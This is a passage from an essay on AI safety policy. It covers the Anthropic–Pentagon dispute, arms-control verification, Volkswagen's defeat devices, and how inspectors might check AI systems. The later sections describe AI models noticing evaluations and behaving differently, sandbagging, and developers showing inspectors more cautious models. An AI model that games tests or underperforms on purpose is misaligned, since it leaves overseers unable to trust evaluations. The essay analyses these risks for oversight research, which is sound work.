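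Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

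### What the dispute means for safer designs

The Washington court didn't order Anthropic to remove its limits. The company could keep them and lose the Pentagon as a customer. But the designation also affects defence contractors, which may have to remove Claude from their Pentagon work even if they don't object to the limits.

For the Pentagon, Anthropic's limits were a capability penalty that it couldn't remove by paying for more copies of Claude, though it could look for another supplier. A law that imposed the same two limits on every developer would remove a less restrictive rival's advantage. But governments usually exempt their own armed forces from such laws, as the EU did, so a developer might have to compete without that protection in the market where customers most want the limits removed.

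The court's reasoning about training may matter beyond this dispute. If a developer's influence over a model's behaviour can count as a supply-chain risk, a model trained to be cautious is harder to sell to the military than one with a filter the military can switch off. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the ruling against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

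The Pentagon's worry about reliability is reasonable. Soldiers could die if software refused an order during an operation, and a commander can't pause to negotiate with the supplier. But this is a stronger reason to choose a different supplier for combat systems than to bar Claude from every contractor's defence work, including jobs such as drafting documents.

### Can civilian rules survive a military exemption?

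Several civilian rules have survived alongside military exemptions. American car emission standards didn't apply to the Army's combat vehicles, and the ban on civil supersonic flight over land didn't apply to Air Force pilots. Civilians couldn't easily use the exempt products, since tanks are impractical for commuting and fighters can't carry airline passengers.

Exempt AI systems could be much closer to civilian ones. A developer might train one model, sell a restricted version to the public and give the armed forces a less restricted one. Anthropic's separate government version of Claude shows that a developer will maintain two versions for a large enough customer. If the safeguards can be separated from the model, as filters can, removing some of them for the armed forces needn't weaken the public version. The regulator can keep enforcing the civilian rules, as long as nobody steals or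 leaks the military version.

A government would find it harder to keep civilian and military markets apart if civilian rules required a different kind of model. Suppose it allowed only non-agentic AI for civilian use but paid developers to build agents for the military. Those developers would have the staff, methods and weights needed to make the banned agents, and could supply one to a civilian customer by copying a file. The government would have a strong reason to keep improving its agents unless rival states also agreed to limit theirs.

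The cost of maintaining two versions could also affect what civilians get, as it did with export-grade encryption. If an AI developer's largest customer were an army that wanted fewer restrictions, the developer might avoid that cost by relaxing the safeguards in its civilian product as far as the law allowed.

A government could also extend the exemption to much of the civilian market. The Clean Air Act exemptions went to civilian plants because officials accepted that electricity, chemicals and copper mattered to national security. AI developers could more easily argue that their products matter to national security, since many already supply the armed forces and American officials describe AI as a contest with China. The EU's AI Act would prevent such a broad exemption because it excludes only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. An American AI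 law that copied the wording of section 112 of the Clean Air Act would let the president grant exemptions, which companies could request by email.

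## Have rival states agreed to hold back a militarily useful technology?

Rival states have agreed to hold back militarily useful technology, but rarely. In 1922, the five main naval powers agreed to build fewer and smaller battleships than they could have, and they mostly kept to the limits until the end of 1936. The United States and the Soviet Union later limited some of their missiles. Negotiations over many other weapons failed, often because neither side could check the other's compliance without learning too many of its secrets. AI looks more like those failures. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a way to report incidents to each other, but not to limit what either could build.

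Domestic regulation offers few cases of armed rivals accepting weaker equipment, because governments usually exempt their own forces. Arms control is a closer comparison.

### What the Washington Naval Treaty limited

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were each building larger and more expensive battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty stopped this by limiting individual ships and whole fleets. No new *capital ship*, meaning a battleship or the faster type called a battlecruiser, could weigh more than 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building one for ten years. His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the limits for each navy:

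| Navy | Limit on replacement fleet (tons) | Number of 35,000-ton ships within the limit | Capital ships kept at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 18 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 15 | 22 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 10 |

The first three limits give the treaty's 5:5:3 ratio. At first, Japan's fleet had 60 percent of the American tonnage, as the ratio implied, but Britain's had 116 percent.

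The United States gave up 13 capital ships that it was building, though it turned two into aircraft carriers. The battleship *Washington* was already afloat, and the Navy sank it as a target in 1924. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each. Japan abandoned a programme whose last four ships would have weighed about 47,000 tons each and carried 18-inch guns. In return for accepting a smaller fleet, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands.

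The weight limit imposed a capability penalty. Britain's cancelled battlecruisers would have carried nine 16-inch guns at about 32 knots. The two battleships it built under the treaty, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, carried the same number of guns but reached only about 23 knots. Britain couldn't make up for this by building more ships, because the treaty also limited the total. But its main rivals faced the same limit on each new ship, which is the condition Leike set for companies to bear a large alignment tax.

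### How the navies checked each other

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each government had to tell the others when it started a replacement ship and report the ship's weight, length, width and draft (how deep the hull sits in the water). The others could compare these figures with what their spies and newspapers reported.

A floating ship weighs the same as the water it pushes aside, and a ton of seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet. With measurements in feet, the weight in tons is therefore

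length × width × draft × fullness ÷ 35

where fullness is the share of a rectangular box of those dimensions that the hull would fill. A hull 600 feet long and 100 feet wide, with a draft of 30 feet and a fullness of 0.65, weighs about 33,400 tons. An observer who misjudges the draft by one foot gets the weight wrong by about 1,100 tons. Spies could therefore miss a ship that was 2,000 tons too heavy, but they were unlikely to miss an extra battleship. The British Admiralty accepted this because it thought small violations hardly mattered.

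Some ships exceeded the limits. The treaty explicitly allowed Britain to keep the 41,200-ton *Hood*, but Italy and Japan built several cruisers that were over the separate 10,000-ton limit for smaller warships by about a tenth or more. Britain confirmed this for one of them, the *Gorizia*, only after an accident in 1936 forced the ship into a British dry dock at Gibraltar. Italy also began two battleships in 1934 that it declared at 35,000 tons but that weighed more than 40,000.

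The treaty ended because Japan's leaders had come to resent the unequal ratio, not because of this cheating. In December 1934 they gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. The preamble to its 1936 successor, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, names only the United States, France and Britain. In 1937, Japan began building the *Yamato*, which weighed more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. American intelligence believed for years that the guns were 16-inch, so spying was evidently less reliable against a government determined to keep its shipyards secret.

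Even so, the limits held for over a decade, although navies kept spending on other kinds of ship. Japan's rivals had time to respond when it left, because the battleship *Yamato* took four years to build. A country that abandoned a limit on AI might need only days to retrain a model or switch off its filters.

### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control deals are rare mainly because the openness needed to catch cheating also exposes a country to attack. They call this the *transparency–security trade-off*.

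Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Leaving out a discount for later payoffs, the first state will keep a deal only if

S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

S is the total value the two states save by avoiding an arms race, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. G is the value of having the new weapons compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

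Suppose S is 10, λ is 0.1, G is 60 and k is 1. The expected gain from cheating is 5, so the watcher must detect at least 44 percent of unfinished attempts. If the weapon is more decisive, so that G is 100, the watcher must detect at least 89 percent. Spies and satellites may detect enough attempts. If they don't, the first state has to let inspectors in.

Inspectors also see other things, such as how well a base is defended. If they learn too much, the state that sent them may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. Openness therefore has a minimum useful level and a maximum safe level, and an agreement that relies on inspectors is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. The model implies that the two sides could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming.

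Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for both hiding weapons and protecting him. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

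Between the world wars, governments could count one another's battleships without inspections, but civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspections might have solved that problem, as the Allies had successfully supervised German disarmament in the early 1920s, but Britain opposed them because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. The great powers agreed to no limits on land or air forces.

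During the Cold War, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Both sides signed the ban in 1987 after negotiators found a less revealing method. The method included a sensor outside a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without showing how the other missiles worked.

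These cases support the theory well, though they don't show that the trade-off is always the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two rivals must be open to a deal before it is worth working out how to enforce one. Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaty fits that view better than the theory, since its leaders objected to the ratio, not to being monitored. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that domestic uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

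### Telling weapons from civilian products

In 2023, Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, proposed a theory about which technologies are hardest for states to limit by agreement. In their theory, the difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which reveals more secrets if the technology is widely used.

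They classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. The table gives some examples, with their prediction for AI in the last row:

| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian? | Widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | No | Several agreements |
| Battleships | Yes | Yes | Agreements without inspections |
| Nuclear material | No | No | Agreement with close inspections |
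| Satellites since about 1970 | No | Yes | Repeated failure to ban anti-satellite weapons |
| AI | No | Yes | Failure expected |

A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, so rivals could monitor battleships from outside. But the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so only an inspector inside can tell which. Countries accepted such inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

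Satellites had both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and American officials feared that inspections would reveal sensitive military and commercial secrets. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of problems a "dead zone" and place five technologies in it, including drones and cyber weapons. The only agreement they found for any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

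AI probably belongs in that group too. The same weights can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and access to a model could reveal a great deal about both uses. But five technologies are a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe classified them already knowing the results.

The two theories also differ on why a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 while a similar agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped but put more weight on a change in the missiles, which had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like the rockets that launched spacecraft. If Coe and Vaynman are right, better monitoring could make an AI agreement possible. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation implies that military and civilian AI would also have to become easier to tell apart, and at present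 the armed forces buy versions of commercial models.

A treaty could avoid having to tell military AI from civilian AI by limiting both. Coe and Vaynman raise this possibility for the 1930s, when the great powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Compliance would have been easier to check, but their economies would have lost every truck and car. A treaty that banned all AI agents to restrain armies would similarly impose the capability penalty on every business.

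### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

People who hope for an AI treaty often point to nuclear inspections, although they disagree about whether the comparison works.

Critics of the comparison say AI is much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Someone who steals a model's weights can make more copies of them, while someone who steals bomb-grade uranium has only as much as they stole.

They also point out that AI's military value is continuous, whereas a country either has a working nuclear bomb or doesn't. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough to make a bomb possible. AI has no such threshold, so there is no obvious place to set a limit. A slightly better model might find slightly more flaws in an enemy's software, so each side gains a little from every small violation.

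Defenders reply that only a few companies can make the advanced chips needed to train a leading model. A government can count chips and refuse to export them, as it can with uranium enrichment equipment. Vermeer accepts this argument as long as dangerous models still need scarce equipment.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, but the number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls as methods improve. DeepSeek used 2.8 million hours of chip time for V3, which is about two months on 2,000 chips. A treaty limiting chips would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent the same abilities. Running a copied model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so the nuclear comparison is more useful for agreements about training the largest models than for controlling a model that somebody has already copied.

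### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and both governments announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

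In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can manage now. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit.

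Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described further plans in November. The US and China expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences over AI (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

After Trump and Xi met in China that month, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement Bessent described would go further than the one between Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country has offered a way to check what happens in the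 other's command posts.

So the talks have mostly dealt with how the two countries use AI and respond to accidents. Vaynman and Volpe recommend something similar for technologies in the dead zone, because outsiders can often see what a weapon does even when they can't see how it works. But they usually see it too late to prevent the damage.

### Would armies choose safer AI anyway?

Rivals wouldn't need a treaty if each army preferred the safer design for its own reasons. Unreliable weapons can kill people on their own side. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A commander would gladly pay for a system that makes fewer such mistakes, whatever the enemy does.

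Nuclear weapons partly support this argument. From the 1960s, the United States fitted many of its bombs with coded locks to prevent anyone from setting them off without permission. It needed no agreement with the Soviet Union, because an unauthorised explosion would have been a disaster for the United States too. But the Navy left the locks off its submarine missiles for decades, partly because the capability penalty seemed too high. A submarine that had lost contact with its commanders might have been unable to fire.

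An army also has less reason to care about safety than everyone else does. Suppose that in each battle a faster AI weapon gives an army an advantage worth 10, but has a 1 percent chance of a failure that does the army 500 worth of harm. The expected harm to the army is 5, so it accepts the risk. If the same failure would do a further 5,000 worth of harm to civilians and other countries, the expected harm is 55, far more than the advantage. The army would choose the safer design only if it had to count the harm to others.

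Competition can worsen even an army's own judgment about how much risk to accept. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their opponents. He also worries that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The more a rival gains from speed, the more risk an army may accept to keep up. It may also underestimate that risk, because some faults appear only in combat.

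Safety therefore doesn't conflict with military advantage when it means that a system does what its commander intends. Rivals can share methods for testing this, as Bessent proposed, without weakening themselves. But some safety measures prevent a system from doing something its commander wants, and these do conflict with military advantage. A drone that needs a human to approve each attack can't attack if the enemy jams its radio link, and a non-agentic adviser can't defend a network against an attack that takes seconds. An army would also see little military benefit in a model that reliably refused to help with mass surveillance.

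## Can an inspector tell whether the safety cost has been paid?

An inspector can usually tell whether an AI developer has spent money on safety and followed its own procedures, but can't yet reliably tell whether the resulting system is safe. Testing works badly on a product that behaves differently during tests, as the diesel cars Volkswagen sold for years did. Many AI models can also distinguish tests from real use, although nobody designed them to.

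### How Volkswagen's cars detected a test

Regulators traditionally measured a car's emissions on a *chassis dynamometer*, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in one place. The driver followed a published schedule of speeds, so every manufacturer faced the same test. The main American schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the schedule made the test fair, but it also let manufacturers know exactly what a test looked like.

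Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out how Volkswagen's engine software used this knowledge. When the engine started, the software checked whether some temperatures and the air pressure were within limits, which were so wide that ordinary driving usually met them too. It then treated the journey as a test until the distance travelled no longer matched what a car would have covered by that time in an official test. Later versions stored upper and lower limits on this distance for up to seven test schedules, and switched to normal driving settings once the car had strayed outside all of them.

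Those settings changed how the engine injected fuel and how much exhaust it recirculated. Recirculating more exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but it had to last 120,000. By cheating, Volkswagen avoided paying for a better solution and spared its customers a worse car.

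The detector didn't need to be accurate, because if it mistook a trip to the shops for a test, the car just ran cleanly for a while. In the early 1990s, General Motors used a much cruder clue in its Cadillacs. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so when a driver turned it on, the engine switched to a richer fuel mixture that pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Contag and colleagues also found a timer in the Fiat 500X that cut back the cleaning of a catalyst 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, by which time the standard European test would have finished. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test.

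### How a road test exposed the cars

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to use cars sold under the stricter American limits to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, according to slides from CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University that did the work. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) told a conference that the award for the project was about $69,000.

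The researchers tested a BMW X5, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations*. They put portable measuring equipment in each car and drove it on five routes in California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, give the results, which the table shows as multiples of the legal limit for nitrogen oxides:

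| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a nitrogen oxide trap | About 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | About 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| BMW with urea injection | – | 1 or less, but about 10 on a hilly rural route |

The road trips began with warm engines, which should have reduced emissions, so a cold start couldn't explain the difference. But the BMW's result on the hilly route shows that a high reading doesn't prove cheating, so regulators still had to find out why the Volkswagens were so much dirtier on the road.

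That took nearly 16 months. Thompson and colleagues finished their report in May 2014, and Volkswagen engineers admitted to California's regulators on 3 September 2015 that they had used a defeat device. In the meantime, Volkswagen had improved its test detection. Contag and colleagues found software for the Passat, dated December 2014, that also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has no reason to turn when the car is on rollers. California had already begun investigating the company's cars when that software was dated.

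The software was in about 590,000 cars sold in the United States from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The 2-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, and the 3-litre cars up to nine times. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

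A week after it publicly accused Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would supplement its laboratory tests with other ways of looking for defeat devices, as NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports. By then, a European Commission working group was already adding road tests to the approval process for new cars (ICCT, 2014), and the European Union began requiring them in 2017.

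A road test is harder to cheat because it measures ordinary driving, which is what the regulator cares about. An inspector can also read the engine software. Contag and colleagues automatically searched 926 versions and found a potential defeat device in 406. But they relied partly on technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online, and their method looked for one known type of device. In *VW defeat devices*, the ICCT says outsiders still struggle to find such devices in complex code and offers a seven-step method based on driving the car instead.

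### AI models that can tell when they are being tested

AI researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. The simplest evidence for it comes from reasoning models, which sometimes write in their chain of thought that they may be in a test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a study that tracked such remarks. The share of answers that showed evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent in an early version of a model to 20.6 percent in a late version from the same experimental training run, according to a talk by one of the researchers, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. In separate experiments with OpenAI's o3 model, training intended to improve its alignment at least doubled its evaluation awareness.

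Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) returned to the experimental run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In the full account on OpenAI's website, they report that by the end of training, the model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how its answers would be judged that they couldn't easily tell whether it believed it was being tested. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which only ever made its cars look better, evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse, because the model may notice a test but misjudge what the testers want.

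Other measurements vary widely. Anthropic reported that stated awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that Apollo found it in 16 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models in its experiments hardly ever mentioned being tested. These studies used different tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable. They also count only what a model writes down, so the lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that it is worse than its predecessor at noticing tests or just that it mentions them less often.

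*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking models directly. It showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, mixed together, and asked up to five questions about where each record came from. A record's score was the share of questions the model answered with "test".

They then used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated the two groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test record has a higher score than a randomly chosen real record, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

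This shows what the models can do when asked, not how often they do it unprompted. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and the public collection of real conversations they used may not resemble what a developer's customers send. Still, the scores are high enough to worry an inspector. A detector can make many mistakes and still defeat a test, as Volkswagen's engineers knew. A model that misbehaved only when it assigned a very low probability to being tested could pass nearly every test, even with an AUROC well below 1.

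### Does noticing a test change what a model does?

Some models seem to behave differently when they notice a test, but the measured effect on average scores is small so far. The LessWrong post *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* describes research by the UK's AI Security Institute and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. About 3 to 6 percent of answers mentioned a possible test, and refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common among those answers than among the others.

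Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 percentage point (0.06 × 18). If a model identified tests 80 percent of the time and the same gap applied, the rate would rise by about 14 points. Both estimates assume that identifying the test caused the refusals, which may be wrong because an obviously harmful request is easier both to identify as a test and to refuse.

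Researchers can look for the cause by changing the model's internal calculations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the signals associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of refusals because the scenarios stayed the same.

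An inspector could use this method too, but only with access to the model's weights. The signals aren't unique to one company's models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied linear probes, like those in Anthropic's newer safeguards, to six open-weight models. The probes partly separated test prompts from real ones in all six, with AUROC scores above 0.7.

The AI equivalent of a road test would use real conversations. A developer can take a customer's conversation with an older model and replace the last reply with one from the new model. Li and colleagues found that this approach is weakened by differences in style between models, which affected how test-like a conversation seemed. Replacing as many as nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect, so traces of the older model remained in the conversation.

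The approach is also less suitable for agents. A car on a road test adds only a little pollution to the air, but an inspector can't give an AI agent control of a real company's bank account to find out whether it steals. The inspector has to use a simulated bank, which may contain clues that it isn't real.

### Who is doing the deceiving?

Volkswagen's engineers intended to deceive regulators. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company told regulators that its cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. Evaluation awareness, by contrast, seems to develop as a side effect of training. The LessWrong post found almost none in early versions of an open model that had only learned to predict text, and OpenAI's experimental model acquired it during training meant to improve its abilities.

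The threat of a large fine gave Volkswagen a reason to obey the law or confess, because it knew how much its cars really polluted. An AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests, and the threat of a fine can't make it reveal what it doesn't know. A regulator could at least make the developer check, for example by requiring it to report how often its model mentions being tested.

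Inspectors would also look for different evidence. Volkswagen's detector was a distinct piece of software with stored test schedules, so Contag and colleagues could search for it automatically. A model's ability to notice tests is spread across weights the model also uses for useful tasks. Developers can't simply delete it, because recognising an artificial situation is part of understanding situations in general.

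An AI developer could still cheat on purpose by showing inspectors a more cautious version of its model than customers get, or by training the model to be careful whenever a request resembles a known test. It could then blame the difference in behavior on accidental evaluation awareness.

### Money, procedures, design and behaviour

"Paying the safety cost" could mean several things, and some are much easier to check than others:

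| What the inspector checks | At a power station | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Invoices for a scrubber | Payroll, computing bills and testing contracts |
| Procedures followed | Maintenance and training records | Test logs, approvals and incident reports |
| Design of the system | A scrubber connected to the chimney | Weights, and the software around them |
| Behaviour | Samples of chimney gas | The model's answers and actions |

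Checking an AI developer's spending or procedures is much like checking a factory's. An accountant who has audited a steelmaker can examine a developer's payroll, and an inspector can check whether somebody signed off on a test before a model was released. Other industries that depend on software already work this way. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that requires developers to document their work throughout a program's life so that aviation authorities can audit it.

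But neither spending money nor following procedures guarantees safety. In *Safety Tax*, ten minutes of training transformed a model's answers to harmful questions, while a developer could spend millions on safety work that achieves nothing. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when a tsunami hit reactors that were not ready for it. The research found that operators and officials had complied with formal procedures while deliberately overlooking uncomfortable facts.

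An inspector at a power station can check the paperwork by examining the scrubber and measuring the chimney gas. The measurement is still meaningful the next day, because the station burns similar fuel in a similar way. Someone inspecting an AI model has no such check, because reading its billions of weights doesn't show what it will do, and a test covers only a tiny share of the requests that customers might make. The model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

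### Certifying that an AI system can't act

A rule that allowed only non-agentic AI would depend on inspectors checking each model's design. Suppose a developer applies to certify a model that only answers questions. The inspector confirms that the model can't send emails, run programs or spend money, and issues the certificate.

A customer then writes a short program that

1. gives the model a goal, such as finding the cheapest freight carrier and booking it
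2. asks what to do next
3. carries out the answer, for example by opening a website or filling in a form
4. tells the model what happened, and returns to step 2.

The model still only answers questions, and its weights haven't changed, but together with the customer's program it is an agent. Developers build many AI agents in roughly this way, although they usually also train the model for the job.

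The inspector's certificate would therefore have to cover the whole system, including the software around the model and what that software is allowed to do. If the model is open-weight, the inspector can't know what software customers will add. If it is hosted, the developer can look for long series of requests that report what happened and ask what to do next, but a person following the model's advice by hand might send very similar requests.

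An inspector could instead add such a program during the inspection and measure how well the model performs. A model that fails at simple jobs even with good supporting software would be a reasonable candidate for a certificate. But the result could soon be out of date, because somebody may write better software. The model might also deliberately perform badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

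Training records would help an inspector check whether the developer had rewarded the model for completing long tasks, which is how developers usually make models better agents. This is a check on procedures, so it depends on the records being complete, but it looks for something specific. A full set of records for a training run that took months is also difficult to fake.

Car inspectors rarely face this problem. Owners who removed the emission controls from their diesel pickups also changed a product after its approval, but they had to alter the truck itself, so an inspector could find the change by examining it. The customer's program would be on a separate computer.

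### What chips and electricity can reveal

AI has physical parts that an inspector can count. The specialised chips that train leading models are usually in large data centres. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and the electricity company knows how much power each site uses.

Researchers hope to use these facts to verify agreements between countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, proposes six largely independent methods, so that a country would have to defeat several at once to cheat. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The paper covers only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It also warns that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts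 to defeat it, and that governments could abuse it.

An inspector could use such monitoring by having a developer declare every job its chips had done, then rerunning a random sample of the work and comparing the results. If 5 percent of the declared work were false, checking 50 random pieces would catch at least one false piece about 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^50), so the inspector wouldn't have to repeat the whole training run. But rerunning the work requires the developer's data and weights, which again raises the secrecy problem that has prevented many arms control agreements. Sampling also wouldn't detect work done on chips that the developer never declared.

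Electricity use is a good clue only for large sites. DeepSeek could have done its final training run for V3 in about two months with 2,000 chips. These would have used about 2.8 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. An inspector could easily find a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts, but many ordinary factories use as much as 2.8 megawatts.

The bigger limitation is that inspectors can tell from chips and electricity how much computing a developer did, but not whether it made its model safe. The safety training in *Safety Tax* used less than an hour and a half of chip time. An inspector could hardly detect that training in the records of a data centre that runs for millions of chip-hours. Hardware monitoring is therefore suited to enforcing a ban on training models above a certain size, but it would help much less with a rule that models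 must be safe or non-agentic.

### The inspection arrangements of 2026

The researchers in West Virginia didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, because anyone could buy or rent one. Outsiders can also test an AI model that is on sale, but they need the developer's cooperation to examine a hosted model's weights or training records, or to test a model that isn't yet public. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods without regulators being able to see them.

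Most access for outside evaluators in 2026 was voluntary. According to Forkast, the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for release in June under a voluntary framework that gives evaluators early access to models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside an AI company, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would accept them too.

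Embedded evaluators could learn much more than a tester who sees only a finished model. They could compare versions from different stages of training, as Apollo and OpenAI did, read chains of thought that customers never see, and suppress a model's evaluation awareness to find out whether its behaviour gets worse. They could also notice if a company gave inspectors a different model from the one it used itself. How useful this access is will depend on whether evaluators can choose what to examine and publish what they find, and a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

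Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which makes audits compulsory from 2028. Auditors will probably find it easiest to check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, because this resembles their other work. They could then catch a company that skipped its tests, but they would accept a test's results even if the model had detected that it was being tested.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. These promises all concern procedures. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company for ignoring it.

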